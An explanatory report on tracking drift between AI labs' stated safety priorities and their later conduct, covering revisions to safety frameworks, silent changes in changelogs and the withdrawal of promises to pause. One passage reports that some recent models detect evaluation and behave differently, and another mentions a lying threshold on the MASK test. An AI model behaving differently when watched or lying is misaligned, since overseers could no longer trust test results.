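# Tracking drift between AI labs' stated safety priorities and their later conduct

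## What counts as drift, and what makes an indicator reliable

AI labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Meta and xAI also build such models. All five have published safety statements that describe how they will test a model, what they will do if it proves dangerous, and whom they will tell. Most of these statements are voluntary, and a lab can usually change its own. Drift is a growing gap between an earlier safety statement and the lab's later text or conduct, whatever the motive. Researchers, journalists and regulators look for drift in public evidence such as revised policies, corporate charters, budgets, resignations, court testimony and the reports released with new models.

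### The statements

Mission statements are the broadest statements of a lab's priorities. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward*, a post about its July 2023 pledges to the White House, describes the company's mission as building "safe and beneficial AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual work). Executives also make their own statements. In the same post, Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said the pledges contributed "specific and concrete practices" to the debate over new laws.

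Safety frameworks are much more detailed. These are labs' published policies for testing their models for dangerous abilities and acting on the results. For each danger, such as help with making biological weapons, the lab sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. It then tests each model against that threshold. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has a threshold for models that could help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk.

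METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve and conditions for halting development in eight.

Labs have also made pledges to governments. Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more followed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, recount. The signers made eight promises:

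1. to have their own staff and outside experts probe models for dangers, including biological, cyber and self-replication risks (a practice known as red-teaming);
2. to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and governments;
3. to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from thieves and insiders;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
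5. to develop watermarks or similar means of recognising AI-generated sound and images;
6. to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, proper uses and safety tests;
7. to prioritise research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. to develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

They intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

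At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Naver of South Korea and Zhipu.ai of China, repeated that list almost item for item and went further. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits each signer to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and assign staff and resources to the work. In the extreme, if they could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, they would not develop or deploy it. They reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, but promised to disclose any changes and give their reasons. Four more companies have since joined.

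Governments still rely on requests of this kind. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this period from 90 days.

### Priorities and commitments

A stated priority is a general claim about what a lab puts first, such as "Safety is central to our mission." No single act can keep or break such a claim. A commitment is a lab's published statement that it will do, or already does, a particular thing.

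The verb alone does not show whether a statement is a commitment that can be checked. Under the seventh White House promise, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which names no act that anyone could check. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes current practice, saying that only models that score "medium" or below after safeguards can be deployed, and a single release could violate that. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how labs edit their frameworks, accordingly counts present-tense descriptions of practice as strong commitments.

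Commitments also differ in force. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted the clauses of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action. They classed tests for a few dangers as requested and nothing as demanded, largely because the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can reject the safety advisers' recommendations. They reason partly that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and any voluntary policy would fail on that ground. The scale is more useful for comparing clauses, or two versions of one clause, than for judging a whole document.

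Some commitments are conditional. AI Lab Watch, a website that lists labs' commitments, recommends that labs promise to take certain costly measures on the condition that they are assured their rivals will take them too. Anyone checking such a promise has to establish whether the condition held and what the lab then did. AI Lab Watch also asks labs to keep their plans separate from their binding commitments.

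### Four ways to drift

Suppose an invented lab, Calder, writes in its safety framework: "By June we will appoint a panel of outside testers, and the panel will have thirty days with every new model before release."

Calder could appoint the panel, leave the sentence unchanged, and release its next model after giving the panel nine days. This would be departure, in which a lab's conduct stops matching a text that hasn't changed. A checker needs only the current framework and the dates to find it.

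Calder could also loosen the text itself by changing "thirty days" to "appropriate time", and then allow nine days. A checker who has only today's framework would find Calder fully compliant because, as Zhu points out, an auditor who works from the current text accepts every unannounced change as the new standard.

Calder could also move the sentence from its framework to a blog post on good practice for the industry. The thirty days would still appear in writing, but in a document that binds Calder less. This is relocation, and a checker has to read the blog as well as the framework to distinguish it from removal.

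Finally, June could pass with no panel, and nobody at Calder might withdraw the promise or mention it again. A lapse like this leaves no edited text and no release that breaks the promise, and for a while it looks the same as a delay. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* recounts a late April 2024 Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the early access to models that they had agreed to at the Bletchley summit the previous November. A reader that spring could not have known whether the access was late or would never come.

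### When a change is not a retreat

Some promises should be rewritten. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of Anthropic's February 2026 revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that labs write these policies before they know which safeguards will matter, so a rigid promise can commit them to the wrong work. For example, he says the old policy pushed Anthropic to concentrate on protecting model weights, and he worries that ordinary security improvements suffered as a result. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old thresholds also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

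Karnofsky, who was defending his own work, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its earlier promises were more binding than they were. He proposes that people judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That standard is reasonable for judging a policy, but it is less useful for deciding how far to rely on the lab's next promise. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons, but report that some readers still lost trust in its commitments. An outsider can check whether the lab pointed out the change, gave a reason and replaced the old commitment. The definition of drift leaves out motive because outsiders mostly can't check it.

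A change in a lab's written policy does not prove that its practice has changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 version dropped that language. Yet Williams and Freund found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, but had weakened its promise of stronger ones later. Practice also changes while the text stays the same. Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal rules and its daily activity. A lab could, for example, keep every sentence of its framework while its staff stopped following it. Comparing texts therefore shows how a lab's promises have changed, but tracking its conduct requires separate evidence.

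### Five tests for an indicator

An indicator is any piece of public evidence used to judge whether a lab has drifted. Five tests help determine how reliable it is: baseline, visibility, cost, normal rate and timing.

A reliable indicator needs a dated, specific statement to measure against. Makanju called the White House pledges specific and concrete, but when Wang and colleagues tried to score companies on them, they found the wording often vague and first had to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. Tech Policy Press' *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* had already argued that the deliverables needed specific timelines. The pledges' scope also changed. In July 2023, those that mentioned particular models applied to models more powerful than any yet released. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signer's own best.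 A company behind the leaders could therefore release many models that the July wording didn't cover, while the September wording would cover each one that beat the company's previous best. So a finding that a company "broke its White House pledge" means little unless the writer specifies which version of the text and which model.

One test of an indicator is whether outsiders can see it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) defines verifiable claims as those whose truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. OpenAI's February 2025 account of its own record lists system cards for products including GPT-4o, o1 and Sora. These are reports on a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and anyone can read them. The account also mentions "significant investments" in cybersecurity but gives no figure that outsiders could check. Missing public evidence does not prove that a company broke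 a promise. Wang and colleagues gave a company zero on a question when they found no public proof of compliance, but they stress that it may have complied in private, since only the sixth promise required public reporting. Labs' accounts of their own edits can also be incomplete. By Zhu's strict measure, about two-thirds of the material changes that labs made to their commitments were silent revisions, meaning that the lab's own account did not identify them.

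A published test result may accurately report how a model behaved during the test but misrepresent how it behaves otherwise, because some recent models can detect that they are under evaluation and behave differently. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

*Cost: would a lab that did not mean it find the signal expensive to send?* CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price, in politics, reputation or money, if it backs down. It distinguishes four kinds:

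- tying hands, where the sender makes a public promise that would be embarrassing to break;
- sunk costs, which the sender pays from the start, as with a large testing facility;
- installment costs, which fall due over time, as with continuing verification;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but may later recover, as with research into models that people can interpret more easily.

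An executive's remark is weak evidence of a lab's priorities because it is easy to make. A safety framework is stronger evidence because it constrains the lab somewhat, and Karnofsky says that one aim of such policies was to make falling short embarrassing. Giving up sales is stronger still because it costs the lab money. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld the model from the public because of its hacking abilities, giving access only to selected partners. The decision had some benefit for Anthropic, since describing a model as too dangerous to sell advertises the company's skill, but a lab indifferent to safety would probably have sold it.

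An indicator's reliability depends partly on how often the same thing happens at labs that keep their promises. As an example with invented figures, suppose four safety researchers leave a lab in one year, and that this happens in 80% of years at labs that are drifting and 60% of years at labs that are not. The resignations multiply the odds of drift by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, so someone who thought drift was 50% likely should now think it 57% likely. If the figure for steady labs were 10%, the odds would rise eightfold and the same person should move to 89%. How much the resignations prove therefore depends almost entirely on the rate at steady labs, which outsiders seldom know. Zhu's two-thirds figure for silent revisions has the same problem, because nobody can say whether it is high without similar measurements for other regulated standards.

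One test of an indicator is whether the evidence arrives while someone can still act on it. Wang and colleagues published in August 2025, using information up to the end of 2024, and judged that what companies had done to fulfil promises more than two years old remained highly uncertain. By then the companies had long since released the models in question. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave society exposed. Timeliness also often conflicts with the other tests. Sworn testimony is risky to fake but tends to come years after the events, while a chief executive's post appears the same day but takes almost no effort to write.

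## Comparing successive versions of safety frameworks

A safety framework is easier to check for drift than most of a lab's other statements because each version is a dated document that anyone can save and compare with the next. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, logs edits to these frameworks as they appear. Zhu's September 2026 study measured how much of the change between versions the labs had disclosed.

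The study covers the twelve developers that published a framework after the Seoul summit: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Five had published only one version. The other seven had made 19 revisions in total, and Zhu compared the old and new texts of twelve of these, commitment by commitment.

### From two files to a list of changes

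Comparing versions starts with saving a copy of each file, because labs sometimes replace a document without changing its web address or version number. Zhu computed a hash for each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and found nine such replacements. Most corrected a spelling, a link or the formatting. Two days after posting its August 2025 framework, xAI removed "AISI", the usual abbreviation for a government AI safety institute, from a list of organisations with which it had identified topics for its biological-weapons filter. Zhu judged that edit immaterial.

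Meta made a more serious replacement in March 2025, when it posted a new file of its framework that was still labeled "version 1.1". Meta had deleted a few words from the statement of scope, so the framework now covered only models that exceeded the most capable ones in existence, where it had previously also covered models that matched them. Copies of version 1.1 downloaded in February and April would therefore contain different policies.

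The researcher next lists the commitments. A sentence counts if the lab is its subject and it either contains a verb of commitment, from "must" to "may", or describes a practice in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count. The researcher then looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject, even if the lab has moved or reworded it, and gives each commitment one of five outcomes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a non-binding section. Commitments in the new version with no counterpart in the old one count as added. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weakened. The twelve comparisons produced 710 rows.

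A change to a commitment is material only if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how binding it is, what the lab discloses or what follows from a result, so rewording alone is not material. Small words can still affect whether a change is material. If a lab promises tests "including" tests for cyberattacks, deleting the reference to cyberattacks is material, because "including" commits the lab to every item that follows. The deletion would be immaterial if the lab had written "for example" instead.

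The last step is to read the lab's own account of the revision, which may be a changelog, an announcement or a redline (a marked-up copy showing every deletion and insertion). The change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. It is partly announced if the lab named the commitment, or the class it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework, and now promises one at least every twelve months, but it described this in its changelog only as "adjusting the update cadence". The change is silent if the lab didn't mention it in the account at all.

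Zhu turns these counts into two rates:

- strict silent revision rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient silent revision rate = silent ÷ all material changes

The strict rate suits readers who rely on the changelog alone to learn what happened to a promise, while the lenient rate suits those who use it only to find passages worth rereading.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

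OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced a "Beta" version from December 2023 and included a change log of twelve numbered items. Zhu counted 41 commitments in the Beta. OpenAI kept nine without material change, strengthened two, and weakened, removed or moved the other 30. It also added ten commitments, which brings Zhu's count of material changes to 42.

OpenAI announced 18 of the 42 changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce the other 10. The strict rate, which counts partly announced changes as unannounced, is (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57, and the lenient rate is 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24. Both figures are rough because there are so few changes, and the 95% interval for the strict rate runs from 0.42 to 0.71.

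One of the ten silent changes concerned outside scrutiny. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, so that outsiders could test them in more depth. In version 2, OpenAI commits to working with independent evaluators only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". None of the twelve items mentions this change or a new footnote, which says that a model derived from one below the "High" danger threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that its abilities have risen significantly.

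OpenAI's change log openly listed other loosened promises. A new clause lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI also decided to handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in their headline the next day in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

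OpenAI's announcement post, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the revision brought a sharper focus and "stronger requirements". An outside critic partly agreed, despite the count of 30 losses and two gains. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old one. It praised the more sensible structure and the attention to misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers did not intend) used inside the company, but it also called the framework underspecified and "totally inadequate". A count of changes gives a footnote about derived models the same weight as a promise of government access, so it can show how many promises a lab loosened but not whether the policy as a whole got worse.

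Comparing versions also cannot show that an expected update is missing, because there is no new text to compare. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached "Critical", the highest danger level. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same day that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, and still linked to the April 2025 framework. Saying that it expected to update the framework is weaker than promising to do so, and OpenAI may have had good reason to finish its tests first.

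### What labs left out of their own accounts

Eight of the twelve revisions came with some account from the lab. Zhu calls an account itemised if it lists individual changes and narrative if it describes the revision in prose.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
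| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
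| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

So 64% of the 392 material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The other four revisions were xAI's, and they contained 88 material changes. xAI published no account of any of these changes, so it has no rate, and any lab that explains none of its changes would likewise be left out of the table.

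The rates of unannounced change depend on how finely the researcher divides the text. Labs tend to describe their changes by theme, so counting one broad promise as three commitments raises the rate. Zhu recalculated using whole sections, and counted a section as announced if the lab had announced any change in it. Even on this basis, which favors the labs, 49% of the 170 changed sections were unannounced on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

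Lists did slightly better than prose, with strict rates of 61% and 70%, but eight revisions are too few to show that the difference is real. Of all the ways to shuffle the labels "itemised" and "narrative" among the eight, 13% give a gap at least as large.

Zhu argues that the number of separate items in an account matters more than its form. The strict rate tends to fall as the number of items rises (a rank correlation of −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation), while the account's length in words correlates more weakly with the rate (−0.24). But the relation with the number of items is fragile. Microsoft and DeepMind each published six items for their 2026 revisions and ended up at opposite ends of the table. When Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation weakened to −0.13.

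Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy ran to more than 14,000 words, much of it on why the company was withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally, but 58 of the 86 material changes were still silent on the strict reading. Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It had also moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document, but the account did not connect those commitments to that document.

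### Redlines against changelogs

Only Anthropic publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Because a redline shows every edit, Zhu gave those five revisions a silent rate of zero without tracing them. Zhu then tested this assumption on one of them, the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1. Of the 61 commitments compared, 56 were unchanged, four were weaker and one was new. All five changes appeared in the redline. Without it, a reader of Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five changes on the strict reading and one on the lenient reading.

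One weakness of a redline is that it marks a new date the same way as a new rule. This one contained 15 marked passages, six of them editorial. For two of the five material changes, Anthropic published nothing that said whether the promise was now stronger or weaker, so readers had to work that out themselves. That is manageable with 15 passages but would be much harder in a wholesale rewrite, where nearly every line is new.

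The best record would include a redline, a list of material changes and their direction, and the old files, so that readers can check the list. Anthropic's compliance document has a changelog covering four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the site that hosted them, so nobody outside the company can now verify the changelog.

### Which way the promises moved

Across all twelve revisions, Zhu traced 306 commitments that changed materially between the old version and the new one. Labs had weakened, removed or relocated 230 of them (75%). The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one lab is excluded, and falls to 70% when changes that went both ways are excluded.

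Several of the weakened thresholds lost a number. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind set a threshold for models that could speed up AI research until progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 drops the "2x" and replaces the dated baseline with "from historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". By Zhu's own rule, the loss of the "2x" need not be material, because it was only an example. The loss of the dated baseline and a reduction in scope are stronger grounds for calling this a weakening. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research, whereas the new one covers only a model that "has been used" that way.

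xAI's lost number was a limit on lying. In its December 2025 framework the company said it would deploy a system only if its dishonesty rate was "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a test of whether models lie. The limit was loose, since a model could be dishonest in almost half the cases and still pass, but an outsider could compare a published score with it. In the June 2026 version xAI replaced it with a general statement about judging whether each risk is acceptable, and gave no figure.

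Some revisions strengthened more commitments than they weakened. DeepMind's version 3.1, published in April 2026, strengthened ten and weakened six. Meta's revision that month strengthened 13, weakened 11 and added 57. Meta acknowledged its most obvious retreat in its changelog, writing that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

The 75% is the share of changes to existing commitments that were weakenings, so it leaves out Meta's additions and the rest of the 173 new commitments across the twelve revisions. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. That figure would be too favorable to the labs, partly because the only public English text of Naver's first framework is a summary, which makes some of its old commitments look new. Still, it would be wrong to say that three-quarters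 of all the labs' changes were weakenings.

Labs were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, which counts partial announcements as silent, 70% of weakenings (130 of 187) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54) were silent. On the lenient reading, which counts partial announcements as announced, the figures were 33% and 30%. Most of the gap therefore comes from partial announcements, which named the topic without saying how it had changed. Labs partly announced 37% of weakenings and 22% of strengthenings.

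### How far to trust the coding

Language models did much of the coding, and no human coded the texts independently of Zhu. A Claude model made the first pass through the 710 rows. Zhu then decided 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Three fresh runs of the same model coded everything again. At least one run disagreed with the existing codes on 249 rows, so Zhu reread these, had new instances of the model code them blind, and corrected 37 more rows.

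These checks lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% because they moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both, fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict figure is therefore more reliable, since the lenient one is sensitive to how the coder separates silent changes from partly announced ones.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty rows. They agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on whether a change was material, and closely on its direction. Agreement on whether the lab had announced the change was weaker, at about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The two models' codes gave strict rates of 52% and 55% for the sample, compared with 58% from Zhu's, so changing the coder shifted the result by a few points but did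 not overturn it. All the models came from Anthropic, one of the labs under study. The two Anthropic revisions in the table are close to the average, which neither shows nor rules out bias. Zhu has released the texts, codes and instructions, so a human team could repeat the coding.

### Scoring one version at a time

Most other studies of frameworks judge a single version. The most thorough is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates labs' risk management. It scored the same twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion could range from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere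 scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, since those industries had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall without new science. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is well designed or whether the company keeps it. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

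DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the scoring, so Stelling and colleagues rescored the affected criteria. Each of the following edits lowered a score. In February 2025 xAI had committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them, but by August it said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to "we may notify". DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and changed a promise that it "will" update its safety arguments to a statement that it may do so if necessary.

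The timing of a change to a safety framework can make it look worse. xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and the August 2025 version left them out. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. xAI may have concluded that the thresholds were badly set, or it may have removed them because its own model had exceeded them. It gave no reasons, and the text fits either explanation. Stelling and colleagues conclude more generally that outsiders cannot easily tell whether a framework has been adapted or weakened without a changelog and reasons for the changes.

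They cite Anthropic's version 3.0 as evidence that a lab can do better, because the company explained its reasoning at length. Zhu found that two-thirds of the changes in that revision were unannounced. Both are right, because Anthropic fully explained why it had changed its most important promise but did not list all the other promises it had changed. Readers need the reasons to judge whether a retreat was sensible and the full list to know what to ask about, but current laws mostly require reasons.

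Coggins and colleagues examined what version 2 of OpenAI's framework permits, as opposed to what it appears to promise. They call this an affordance analysis, after a psychological theory about the actions an object makes possible for its users. They sorted the framework's clauses by force and compared it with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk, finding that OpenAI prioritized testing in only three. They also note that the chief executive can make decisions without the safety advisers' involvement, though a board committee may reverse them.

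Coggins and colleagues' claim that the framework "encourages" OpenAI to deploy models of medium danger is less convincing. They infer it from the removal of the labels "low" and "medium", but the Beta already allowed OpenAI to deploy medium-rated models. An analysis of one version cannot show whether a permission is new. Applying the same method to both versions would have shown that this permission was already in the Beta and that the permission to relax safeguards when a rival does so was new.

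That permission also shows that a silent revision rate does not measure how serious a change is. Coggins and colleagues treat the permission as one of the framework's most serious faults, and Stelling and colleagues marked DeepMind down for a similar clause. OpenAI set three conditions on using its own clause: the change must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, the company must acknowledge it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. Zhu counts the clause as a weakening that OpenAI fully announced, so it lowers the company's silent revision rate.

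### Blind spots or selective display

Two theories of organisations could explain why so many changes go unmentioned. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, studying the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described "structural secrecy", in which specialisation prevents people in any part of an organisation from seeing the sum of its deviations. In a lab, the people who write the changelog would record the changes they meant to make and overlook the rest, but there would be no reason to expect the omissions to favour the lab. Under the second theory, decoupling, a lab that keeps up its formal rules partly for show would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens.

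Zhu finds that the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits the second theory but does not infer intent from it, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about their new measures. The gap runs in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account. In four of those seven, however, the lab had strengthened four or fewer commitments, so one or two changes could reverse the result.

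DeepMind also accounts for much of the gap between weakenings and strengthenings. Across its two revisions, it fully announced none of its 23 weakenings but 11 of its 17 strengthenings. On the strict reading, the other labs left 65% of weakenings and 59% of strengthenings silent, so excluding DeepMind shrinks the gap from 18 points to 6. DeepMind's own record looks much like selective display, especially since it described a vaguer threshold as sharpened. The case is weak for the industry as a whole, because labs left 62% of their additions silent on the strict reading, which is odd if they were intent on advertising them, and Meta and OpenAI openly listed some of their least flattering edits.

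Blind spots probably explain most of the silence, though selective display is a real possibility at particular labs. Drafts and internal messages could settle the question, but labs rarely publish them. Under either explanation, Zhu's proposed remedy is for labs to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline would supply most of that list, because software can produce one from the two files without anyone at the lab having to notice a change or choose to mention it.

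## The withdrawal of promises to pause

The most demanding commitment in a safety framework is to stop training, or withhold a finished model, when a lab's safeguards lag behind its models' abilities. Most frameworks have contained some version of this promise, but many worded it loosely from the start. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and did not make clear who would make the final decision. Anthropic made one of the clearest promises and withdrew it in February 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also changed what they would do with a dangerous model.

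### Anthropic's promise, version by version

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, so it was promising to stop if it failed to meet some standards it had not yet written. Williams and Freund point out one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency" such as a clearly bad actor whose recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe.

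In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the general promise to pause with interim measures. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve quicker or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic also widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would invest significantly in arguing for regulation to the US government.

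Some promises to pause survived these changes. In version 2.2, Anthropic still said it would monitor models during training and pause if one became as capable as a model that required ASL-3 security while that security was not yet in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this promise too. Zhu found that it was replaced by a commitment to delay when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, but only while the company believes it has "a significant lead".

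The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Its commitments to delay cover only "highly capable" models, and the bar for that label is very high. Either the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. What Anthropic must do with such a model depends on its rivals:

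- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at or near this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
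- If a careless competitor is close behind, or Anthropic cannot tell, it has made no commitment to delay.

Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so the first two commitments may seldom apply. In the third situation, the old exception would also have let the company go ahead, and the main change is to the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards that it will raise if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

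After readers asked about pauses outside these situations, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.4 says the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where no commitment applies. This statement describes an attitude, so no outsider could show that Anthropic had violated it.

Anthropic has also revised the definition of a highly capable model twice since February. In July it decided that a model would not qualify on grounds of speed if the overall pace of progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools were making research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. The company said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, which has been hard to define. But the same definition determines when the delays apply, so narrowing it means that what remains of the promise to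 pause covers fewer cases.

### Rivals as a reason to go ahead

OpenAI still commits to reducing the risk sufficiently before it deploys a model above its "High" threshold. Under a clause from April 2025, it can adjust its safeguards, and therefore how much reduction counts as sufficient, if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection.

Two of the conditions on this clause become easier to meet the more careless the rival is. OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, but if the rival has none, almost any safeguard will do. The adjustment also must not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, but people who want a dangerous model can already use the rival's, so a second one adds less risk. Only the duty to acknowledge the adjustment publicly stays the same however careless the rival is.

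Google DeepMind's provision is less specific. Version 3.0 of its framework, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to consider marginal risk when it decides whether to deploy a model. Marginal risk is the danger that a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. Zhu counts the provision as a weakening that DeepMind did not fully announce.

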